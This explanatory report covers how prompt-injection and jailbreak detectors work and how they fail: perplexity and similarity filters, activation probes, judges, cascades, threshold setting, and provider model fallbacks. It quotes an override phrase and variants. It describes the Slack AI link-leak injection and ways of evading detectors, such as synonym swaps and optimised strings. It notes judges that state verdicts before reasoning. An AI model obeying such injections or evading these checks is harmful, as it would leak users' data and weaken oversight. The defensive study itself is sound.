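This is the same as multiplying the probabilities, taking the *n*th root and inverting the result. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

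Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023, after automated attacks began adding strings found by trial and error. These strings often read as gibberish, and a language model assigns them very low probability, which means high perplexity. But Message C is fluent English, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag it. A small model trained mainly on English may also assign high perplexity to code, part numbers and Danish.

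A whole-text average also hides short passages, as it did with injections in long web pages. Replacing 20 tokens of a 1,000-token page with tokens that each have a probability of 0.001 raises the page's perplexity only from 20 to 21.6. As before, the remedy is to measure shorter pieces.

Later work examines the perplexity of individual tokens. Ergün and Onan (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a method by Hu and colleagues that combines each token's perplexity with its context and was effective on several models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes treating the token-by-token values as a signal and looking for sudden changes, but its author hasn't built this yet. Neither idea solves the problem of fluent attacks. In Ergün and Onan's experiments, which used trained classifiers instead of perplexity, single inserted words and misleading opening sentences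 were among the hardest manipulations to detect.

### Control tokens, links, secrets and known attacks

Language models use reserved tokens to mark where a system message or a user's turn begins. An application should encode outside text so that typed characters never become one of these tokens, whether or not it has a classifier. An attempt to include one is still useful evidence of an attack. The main false alarms come from developers who paste logs or ask how a model's format works.

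Links can carry data out of a system. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a case in which a message in a public Slack channel made Slack AI leak private content through a link it showed the user. Remote images are riskier because a program may fetch them without a click, and the pipeline by Rao and colleagues has a rule for them. Other warning signs are a link address that differs from the visible text and a long encoded string at the end of the address, though ordinary newsletters have both because they track who clicks.

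Personal data and credentials are usually poor evidence of an attack. A customer who pastes a card number probably wants help with a payment. But sensitive data makes a mistake more harmful, so an application may mask it or choose a model that runs on the company's own servers. The log should record "one card number" rather than the number itself, so that nobody can steal the number from the log.

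A program can also compare a prompt with past attacks. Rao and colleagues store embeddings of known attacks and block a prompt if its nearest neighbour is too similar. *Beyond Pattern Matching* borrows a method biologists use to compare proteins. The method lines up the prompt's words with each of 187 attack phrases and gives 3 points for an identical word, 2 for a listed synonym, and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. Compared with "ignore all previous instructions", the phrase "ignore all prior directives" would get 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 points out of 12, if both substitutes are on the synonym list. The method also flags requests such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration", because "show" counts as a synonym of "reveal".

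### Sessions and accounts

Someone looking for a weakness in a filter often sends many similar prompts, each slightly different from the last. A classifier that examines one prompt at a time can't detect this pattern, but the application can by counting requests per minute, near-identical prompts, or scores just below the threshold.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* implements the third of these as "fatigue tracking". For every scan from a given source, *x* is 1 if the score was a near miss and 0 otherwise, and the tracker updates a running average:

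*E*(new) = α × *x* + (1 − α) × *E*(old)

When *E* passes a limit and the tracker has recorded enough scans, it lowers the threshold for that source until a quiet period has passed. With a limit of 0.3 and an α of 0.1, invented for this example, four near misses in a row bring *E* to 0.34, which is over the limit. In the paper's test, ten prompts from one source scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7 and got through. The eleventh scored 0.63, and the system blocked it. A prompt from another source also scored 0.63 and passed. The mechanism therefore works as designed, but a single scripted test can't show how many honest users it would block.

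In an email assistant, if a stranger sends ten suspicious emails and the tracker counts them against the mailbox's owner, the victim gets the stricter filter. The tracker needs the channel label to count them against the sender instead.

An account's verified status is most useful for sensitive subjects, where a provider might give a known security firm a more detailed answer than it would give an anonymous visitor.

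These signals all have costs for people who have done nothing wrong:

| Signal | Cost in privacy | Cost in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, character mix | Low, since it needs only the current text | People who mix scripts look suspicious |
| Entropy, perplexity | Low if the reference model runs locally | Smaller languages, dialects and learners' English look unusual |
| Links | An outside checking service learns which addresses people receive | New and small websites look less trustworthy |
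| Personal data, credentials | The scanner has to process secrets | Patterns made for one country's documents protect others less well |
| Similarity to known attacks | The store may contain real users' text | Security staff and teachers quote attacks |
| Session history | The operator has to link a person's messages and keep them | People who share an internet address share a record |
| Verified status | The operator has to collect proof of identity | People without accepted documents get a worse service |

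Session history and verification are the most intrusive signals. An operator can reduce the harm by storing counts instead of texts and deleting them after days rather than years.

### Which added signals helped

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam tested two of his seven techniques by adding them to a set of 26 rule-based detectors. One was the alignment method, and the other looks for a change of author. The second technique measures nine features of style, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and flags a document if neighbouring windows differ too much. It ignores texts of fewer than 100 tokens.

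| Test set | Rules alone | With alignment | With style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset: attacks caught, of 60 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| LLMail-Inject: attacks caught, of 1,000 | 978 | 980 | 978 |
| AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 35 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks flagged, of 97 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| NotInject: harmless prompts flagged, of 339 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Synthetic documents: attacks caught, of 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 |

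Alignment helped where attackers had paraphrased familiar commands, as in the deepset collection, and it caused no false alarms on that collection's 56 harmless prompts. It added little on LLMail-Inject, where the rules already caught nearly everything. On AgentDojo, it caught one more attack but flagged three more harmless tasks, which is a poor trade-off. Neither technique changed the results on a sixth set, AgentHarm, which tests for harmful tasks rather than injections.

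The style detector improved results only on the synthetic documents, which Munirathinam had built knowing what his detectors measure. He then made 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections written in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The style detector caught none of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents. The combined system, which used both techniques and the rules, caught 22 and also flagged two clean documents.

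This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that combining signals works, because the test has no result for the rules alone. Since the style detector caught nothing by itself and produced two false alarms, the system would probably have done as well or better without it.

Munirathinam also tried attacks aimed at each technique. When he replaced the listed words with synonyms missing from the list, the alignment method went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to none. When he shortened the texts, the style detector also caught none. The full system, which by then included a neural classifier, still caught all 20 shortened attacks, and 14 without that classifier. Those attacks targeted only the style detector, so they don't show how well the system would handle someone trying to evade all of it.

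A fourth technique, alongside fatigue tracking, gives an agent decoy tools that no legitimate task needs. A call to one is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. The paper claims perfect precision, which seems too confident because a model can call a tool by mistake. The remaining three techniques are still proposals.

### Reading the main model's activations

As the main model reads a prompt, every layer of its network turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses these numbers as its features:

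*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

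The main design question is how to turn one score per token into one score per prompt. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared three methods on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The first probe averages the activations over all tokens. The second computes a running average of the token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value. The third adds a question about harmfulness to the end of the prompt and uses the activations there.

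Suppose 997 tokens score 0.1 and three neighbouring tokens score 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.102, barely above that of a harmless text. The running average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8. In the experiment, the first probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which uses 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The running-average probe, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate uses about 0.1%, beat a classifier that uses 2%. The probe with the added question did about as well as the running-average probe but uses around 3%. Some of these compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

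Google DeepMind faced the same problem with much longer texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to find requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories and ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
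|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The plain average missed almost every long attack. The running average found them but also flagged one in seven long harmless prompts, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also missed most long attacks until the team trained it on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest. It handled long prompts well after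 training only on shorter ones.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a classifier can miss many attacks and still have a low error. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21% of them. Flash and Pro both rank ahead of the probe in the results table, although one sentence in the paper describes a probe as outperforming every language model. The better argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as either model. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

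Anthropic's 2026 probe reads all layers and covers the model's reply as well as the prompt. During training, it averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. Each label applies to a whole conversation, even when the first half is harmless, so training weights each position by exp(*z*), where *z* is the smoothed score before conversion to a probability. Three positions with scores of 0, 0 and 3 get weights of about 5%, 5% and 91%. The penalty is then small for scoring a harmless opening low, but large for a confident false alarm.

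In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, this probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the combined system and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the previous system. By itself, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which would mainly affect researchers and students.

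### What injection probes learn

Probes can also screen the documents and tool results an agent reads. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Their study of six open models gives a reason to distrust the near-perfect test scores of such probes.

The usual test compares the moment when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversation. These moments also differ in position and in the amount of text. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the text or the model's activations. (AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5.)

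They then built fairer comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice. They also added twins and look-alikes to the training data, along with attacks in plain text. These are the median shares that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

| Test case | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: new training data | New applications: standard probe | New applications: new training data |
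|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe had largely learned to recognise a point in the conversation and a style of formatting. Better training data removed most of the false alarms, but the new probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications. In familiar applications, a third of harmless instructions still triggered it, which would cause frequent false alarms in a mailbox full of requests between colleagues.

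Reading activations may not be necessary. A TF-IDF classifier with the same training data distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts about as well as the probe or better. But its threshold didn't carry over to new applications. With a threshold chosen on the old applications, it caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent there, while the probe caught 82%. These results come from one benchmark that reuses the same attacker accounts, so both classifiers may have learned to recognise an attacker's address.

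An attacker who knows about a probe can also design prompts to evade it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on one layer of a small open model caught every plain injection at a 5% false-positive rate. The researchers then used full access to the model to find a string that lowers the probe's score, and recall fell to 48%. The same string reduced a separate text classifier's recall only from 62.5% to 60%. Strings found this way often read as gibberish, so a perplexity filter might catch some of the attacks the probe misses.

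## Combining the signals and choosing an action

An application may have several signals about one email, such as a wording score, a channel label and a count of invisible characters. It has to combine them into a decision while the user waits, so the classifier's speed matters as well as its accuracy and price.

### Kinds of classifier

A rule checks for a fixed pattern in less than a millisecond, and the log records exactly which rule matched. A linear model, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine, adds up weighted features, so an operator can look up which words raised the score. A fine-tuned encoder, such as DeBERTa, is a small neural network, pretrained on general text, that developers train further on labelled prompts. It takes context into account, but its classifications are hard to explain.

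A language model can also act as a judge. The operator describes in plain words what to flag, and the model returns a verdict, often with an explanation.

| Kind | Typical time per prompt | Explanation | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Under 1 ms | The rule that matched | Only for testing |
| Linear model | A few ms | The weight of each feature | Usually thousands |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Tens of ms on a graphics processor | Hard to trace | Usually thousands |
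| Language model as judge | Tens of ms to several seconds | Written reasons, not always the real ones | Few, plus a test set |

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured several of these on the same jailbreak data. They collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks, and ran three tests. In the first, they trained and tested on a mix of all nine sources. In the second, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. In the third, they disguised the prompts from the first test with look-alike digits, misspellings and invisible characters.

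| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | F1, disguised | Time | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.964 | 27.0% | 0.910 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 26.0% | 0.948 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |
| Mamba | 0.960 | 97.5% | 0.927 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |

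LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Like the support vector machine, it runs on an ordinary processor and uses TF-IDF. Gemma 2B is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier. Mamba is a 130-million-parameter network that reads text in order and keeps a running internal summary.

On familiar prompts, Gemma costs 80 times as much as the support vector machine and scores one point higher on F1. The prices are rough because the researchers timed the models on bigger machines than the ones they priced and sent one prompt at a time. A busy service would process prompts in batches, which lowers the cost per prompt on graphics processors.

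The lightweight classifiers missed about three-quarters of the attacks from new sources. Mamba seems to avoid these misses, but its published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. It may also have had an unfair advantage from training on the supposedly new sources, because the researchers appear to have used a single trained version for all three tests, and the mixed collection contains those sources. Training Gemma on that collection raised its F1 on those sources from 0.795 to 0.997.

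The models' ranking reversed on the disguised prompts. DeBERTa and Gemma scored below 0.71, which is what a program that flags every prompt would score. Mamba had seen disguised prompts in training. Normalising the text first would probably have helped the other models, at least with the invisible characters.

### Judges that follow a written policy

Mistral's Shieldstral, which Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, builds into a sample application, is a judge with 3 billion parameters. It receives the operator's policy, one yes-or-no question and the text to check, then answers with a single token. The application doesn't use the answer itself, but the probabilities behind it:

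score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.6 and other tokens the remaining 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. An operator can use different policies and thresholds for a public support chat and an internal security lab without training a new model. The operator still needs to test the score on real prompts, because 0.33 doesn't mean that a third of such prompts are attacks.

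Decision models are a newer variant. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that they often read an email and all the questions about it in one pass, then return a probability for each option without writing any text. Answering therefore takes about as much computation as reading the input. Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails based on hard cases from its own work. It required 99% precision because a false alarm removes a real email from someone's inbox.

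Every open model that Abnormal ran itself caught only a small fraction of the attacks at that level. The OpenAI Decisions API caught most of the attacks that luna-6-max, a costlier language model, caught. Abnormal sells email security and has an interest in how people judge such tools, although the two commercial decision models are other companies' products. As with the WildChat test, precision would be lower in a real mailbox, where attacks are much rarer.

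*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Rob Geada, Mac Misiura and Cyril, Red Hat, 2026) compares Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat (2026) describes its guardrails as a service that can combine models that detect abuse, jailbreaks, prompt injections and gibberish with language checks and custom rules. Red Hat sells the platform the guardrails run on, so a buyer has reason to want an outside test too.

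Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested models, so the benchmark's independence is also open to question. It covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently and prints the instructions it gave each model, which at least lets others repeat the test.

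### Letting several models argue the case

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tests whether a judge makes fewer mistakes when it has to consider both sides. One model writes the case that the prompt is harmless, another writes the case that it is an injection, and a judge reads both and decides. The paper compares this arrangement with a single judge, using three language models small enough to run on a local computer.

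The attacks in the table are 5,000 emails from LLMail-Inject, a public email-injection contest. The 330 harmless prompts come from NotInject, the collection full of words typical of attacks.

| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Harmless flagged, single judge | Harmless flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
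| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms and missed many more attacks. That is also what happens when an operator simply raises a threshold, and the study didn't compare the two systems at the same false-positive rate. It is therefore unclear whether the argument adds anything. Phi is an exception on these emails, but on a further benchmark from the company Qualifire, CourtGuard caught fewer jailbreaks than the single judge with all three models. (The paper gives two different figures for Gemma with CourtGuard, 65% and 83%, both well below the single judge's 99%.)

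Wu and Maslowski acknowledge that CourtGuard is generally the worse detector and that a local judge can take several seconds. Qualifire's small classifier, Sentinel, takes about 0.02 seconds and scores 97.6% on the Qualifire benchmark, but the company tested its product on its own data.

They also noticed that the single judge sometimes gave or implied its verdict before any reasoning, even when told not to. Reasons given after a verdict can't have produced it, so an operator should treat a judge's explanation as a hint for the reviewer rather than as a record of how the judge decided.

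### Three ways to combine signals

The most direct method is to train one model on all the features together. For example, with invented weights, a logistic regression might start at −3, then add 2 if the text contains an override phrase and 2 if it arrived by email.

| Text | Sum | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Message B, the trainer's typed question about the phrase | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
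| A colleague's ordinary email | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Message C, the stranger's email with the phrase | −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 | 73% |

The phrase and the channel together pass a threshold of 50%, but neither does alone. A security newsletter that quotes the phrase would also get 73%, so the model needs another feature, perhaps one for quotation marks. It also needs training examples labeled by channel, and public collections of attack prompts often lack those labels. Majhi and colleagues combined features this way on a small scale by adding eight measurements, such as length and the share of capital letters, to their TF-IDF weights.

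A second method, stacking, keeps the detectors separate and trains a small model on their scores. Each detector can then learn from its own data, and the operator can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The small model has to learn from texts that the detectors didn't see in training, because detectors look more reliable on texts they have seen.

Without training data, an operator can use a simple rule to combine detectors. Suppose two detectors catch 80% and 70% of attacks, each wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent. Flagging a prompt when either detector fires catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% of attacks and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless prompts. Flagging a prompt only when both fire catches 56% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless prompts.

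Real detectors share some of their mistakes, so combining them usually helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors overlapped between the support vector machine and Mamba on familiar prompts, which is a good reason to pair them. Adding Akinrele and Gowda's wording score to RoBERTa produced only small and mixed gains.

The third method, a cascade, saves the expensive classifier for doubtful cases. A cheap classifier blocks prompts with a very high score, passes those with a very low one and sends the uncertain band between them to a slower judge. If the cheap check takes *a* milliseconds, the judge takes *b* and a share *e* of prompts reaches the judge, then

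average time = *a* + *e* × *b*

Suppose the quick check takes 3 ms on every prompt and 5% of prompts then go to a judge that takes 800 ms. The average wait is 3 + 0.05 × 800 = 43 ms, but of every 100 prompts, 95 wait 3 ms and five wait 803 ms. An operator who promises fast replies needs to consider the wait for those five.

The average latency also depends on the traffic. If new kinds of prompt push the share sent to the judge up to 20%, the average becomes 163 ms and the cost of running the judge quadruples.

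A cascade can't catch attacks that its lightweight first stage clears. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the first stage blocks 700, sends 200 to the judge and clears 100. A judge that catches 90% of the attacks it receives would bring the total caught to 880, and a perfect judge would bring it to 900.

### What a cascade did in practice

This problem is severe in GuardChain, a cascade by Majhi and colleagues that runs a set of rules, then LightGBM, then Mamba. LightGBM blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba. It scored 72% of attacks from new sources below 0.35, so the cascade allowed them without running Mamba. The cascade's F1 was 0.573, compared with 0.412 for LightGBM alone and 0.981 for Mamba alone (with the doubts about Mamba's result noted above). Narrowing the range of scores sent to Mamba from 0.35–0.65 to 0.45–0.55 lowered the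 cascade's F1 to 0.478.

On familiar prompts, the cascade's F1 was 0.911, well below the 0.968 of LightGBM alone. The rules are the most likely cause, because they decided about 18% of those prompts before LightGBM ran, and adding them to LightGBM without Mamba lowered F1 to 0.909. On disguised prompts, where the rules decided fewer than 5%, the cascade lost less than a point. A rule that makes final decisions needs to be very precise; otherwise, its result is better used as one more feature.

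GuardChain was also slower than Mamba alone, at 33 ms against 24 ms on familiar prompts, because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba. But it cost less. Majhi and colleagues estimate $3.58 per million prompts on the new sources, against $6.80 for running Mamba on everything. Where speed matters, the support vector machine would make more sense than LightGBM as the cheap stage.

Running the input check alongside the main model can reduce the wait, and Artificial Analysis notes that this is often possible. The application can then hold back the reply until the check finishes. This is safe for a model that only writes text, but an agent must not call any tool that sends or changes something until then.

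### Actions between allowing and blocking

A score of 0.5 is a poor reason either to refuse a request or to carry it out in full. An application has several other options, and the right one depends on who the suspect is.

Asking the user works well against an indirect injection. If Message C contains an instruction to forward the invoices, the user knows whether they wanted that. The application should write the question itself and show the recipient's address, since wording taken from the email could mislead the user. Asking is useless against a jailbreak, because the user may be the attacker. It also stops being useful if the application asks so often that people approve everything.

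Removing tool permissions limits the damage without anyone having to answer a question, and the user loses little unless the task involves sending something. David C recommends doing this when an assistant reads a stranger's email.

Sending prompts to a more restricted model suits subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same question may come from a researcher or a criminal. The user still gets an answer, but with less expert help. Switching models does little against injections, since a weaker model may be just as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

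Holding a request for human review is the most careful option and the slowest. If a service receives a million messages a day and holds 0.1% of them, staff must review 1,000 messages a day, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. Review therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as a large payment.

For the email assistant, the choices might look like this:

| Score | Only a misleading summary is possible | Private documents could leave the company |
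|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed | Proceed, but confirm any sending the user didn't request |
| Middle | Summarise and mark the email as doubtful | Remove the permission to send, or ask the user |
| High | Leave the email out of the summary | Withhold the email, stop any resulting action and alert security staff |

OpenAI similarly advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope, deny unauthorised calls and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval. If nobody is available to review an action, the application should stop it. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also applies its own checks. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex ask the user to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task sent through the API stops.

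### When Anthropic switches models

Anthropic uses fallback to a more restricted model for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and for its successor Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request. Four kinds can trigger a fallback:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware or exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw)
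- a large fraction of biology requests with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology, toxicology and drug design
- attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its output, known as distillation
- a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models.

Blocked requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences currently go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results, memory and connected services, so a document can cause a switch to another model even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

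Users see a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code with a stop reason, so a program that checks only for error codes could miss the block.

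Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and its own tests showed about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now mostly get through, but professional research queries in fields such as virology still trigger fallbacks.

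By contrast, Anthropic trained a stricter cyber classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports.

None of these three Anthropic pages gives a false-alarm rate. The 85% is a relative reduction in fallbacks of every kind, including those Anthropic intends. If nearly every biology query fell back at launch, about one in seven may still do so, but the 85% figure doesn't show how many of those are harmless. Anthropic states that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and model development. The rate for cybersecurity must be higher, but Anthropic's help page doesn't give it. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic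 charges for requests blocked before any output in the three categories with the lowest rates, but not in the others.

### When OpenAI switches models

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that OpenAI may reroute requests to GPT-5.2, an older model, if automated detection flags them as suspicious cyber activity. The flagged requests can include legitimate security work that resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that lets approved people and organisations do such work with fewer interruptions.

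Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an outside guide to OpenAI's coding tool, says users can see the switch in a product notice and in the model name in the response log. Repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account until the user gains trusted access or the restriction ends. The notice may not always have worked. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post from February, a user complains of a silent switch to GPT-5.2, which they discovered only when they checked the logs after replies became slower. One post can't show how common this was or why the switch happened.

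OpenAI expects the measures in *Cyber Safety* to affect a "very small portion" of traffic, a phrase that gives no number and doesn't measure false alarms. A small share of all traffic can also be a large share of one group's work. If security work makes up 1% of requests, and OpenAI reroutes 0.1% of all requests, all from that group, then one security request in ten goes to the older model. Vaughan mentions dozens of false alarms reported by users, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many harmless requests went through.

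Fortune (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Notebookcheck describes these requests as known jailbreak attempts, so the figures measure the share of attacks each model stopped. They don't show how often Astra will refuse legitimate requests. Fortune gives the example of a programmer who wants help finding and patching a flaw in their own software, which the model might mistake for an attack. These OpenAI documents also concern cybersecurity, so they don't establish when, or whether, the company sends biology requests to another model.

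## Setting the threshold and testing for false alarms

Attacks are rare in most applications, so even a classifier with a small false-positive rate can flag far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose an email assistant processes a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier has a recall of 95%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so under 9% of the prompts it flags are attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags only 999 harmless prompts, and about 49% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

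### From base rates to precision

The base rate, π, is the share of prompts that are attacks. If a classifier with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* reads *N* prompts, it flags π × *r* × *N* attacks and (1 − π) × *f* × *N* harmless prompts. Precision is the number of flagged attacks divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so half the flags are right when *f* is about π × *r*, which is 0.095% in this example. For nine flags in ten to be right, *f* has to be a ninth of that, or about 0.011%. Better recall hardly helps, because a classifier that caught all 1,000 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would still be wrong in 91% of its flags.

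F1 says little about this problem when half the test prompts are attacks, which is roughly the mix in several public benchmarks. The table keeps recall at 95% and changes only the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | F1, half the prompts are attacks | Precision, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack | False alarms per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.969 | 8.7% | 9,990 |
| 0.1% | 0.974 | 48.7% | 999 |
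| 0.01% | 0.974 | 90.5% | 100 |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold raises F1 by only 0.005. It's more useful to fix the false-positive rate at a level the operator can tolerate and then compare how many attacks each classifier catches at that rate.

*PromptShield* (2025) makes this point using Meta's first Prompt Guard, a popular lightweight detector. At its default threshold, the detector caught 22.8% of injections and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts. The paper argues that any provider is unlikely to accept that many wrong refusals. On the traffic in the example above, these rates would produce about 130 false alarms for every attack caught.

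### Harmless questions about security

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark built to measure this. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts, divided into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Injections make up 53% of the test portion. All paraphrases and disguised versions of an original prompt stay in the same portion, so a detector can't score well by recognising near-copies of prompts it trained on.

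Five more sets test specific weaknesses. The most important contains 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or how models behave. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of conversations and instructions (LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly). Shire and Kim selected them by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves to resemble attacks as closely as possible. Two people independently reviewed 200 of the 1,472 prompts to check the labels, and they agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

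The study compares seven detectors. Shire and Kim trained three of them on the benchmark's data: TF-IDF with logistic regression, DeBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller neural network. They trained each of these five times from different random starting points and used the other four detectors as published. ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are injection detectors, while Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B have broader safety purposes. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5 or at the detector's default. Results for the three trained detectors are averages over the five runs.

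| Detector | F1 on the main test | Harmless security prompts flagged, public collections | Harmless security prompts flagged, specially written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
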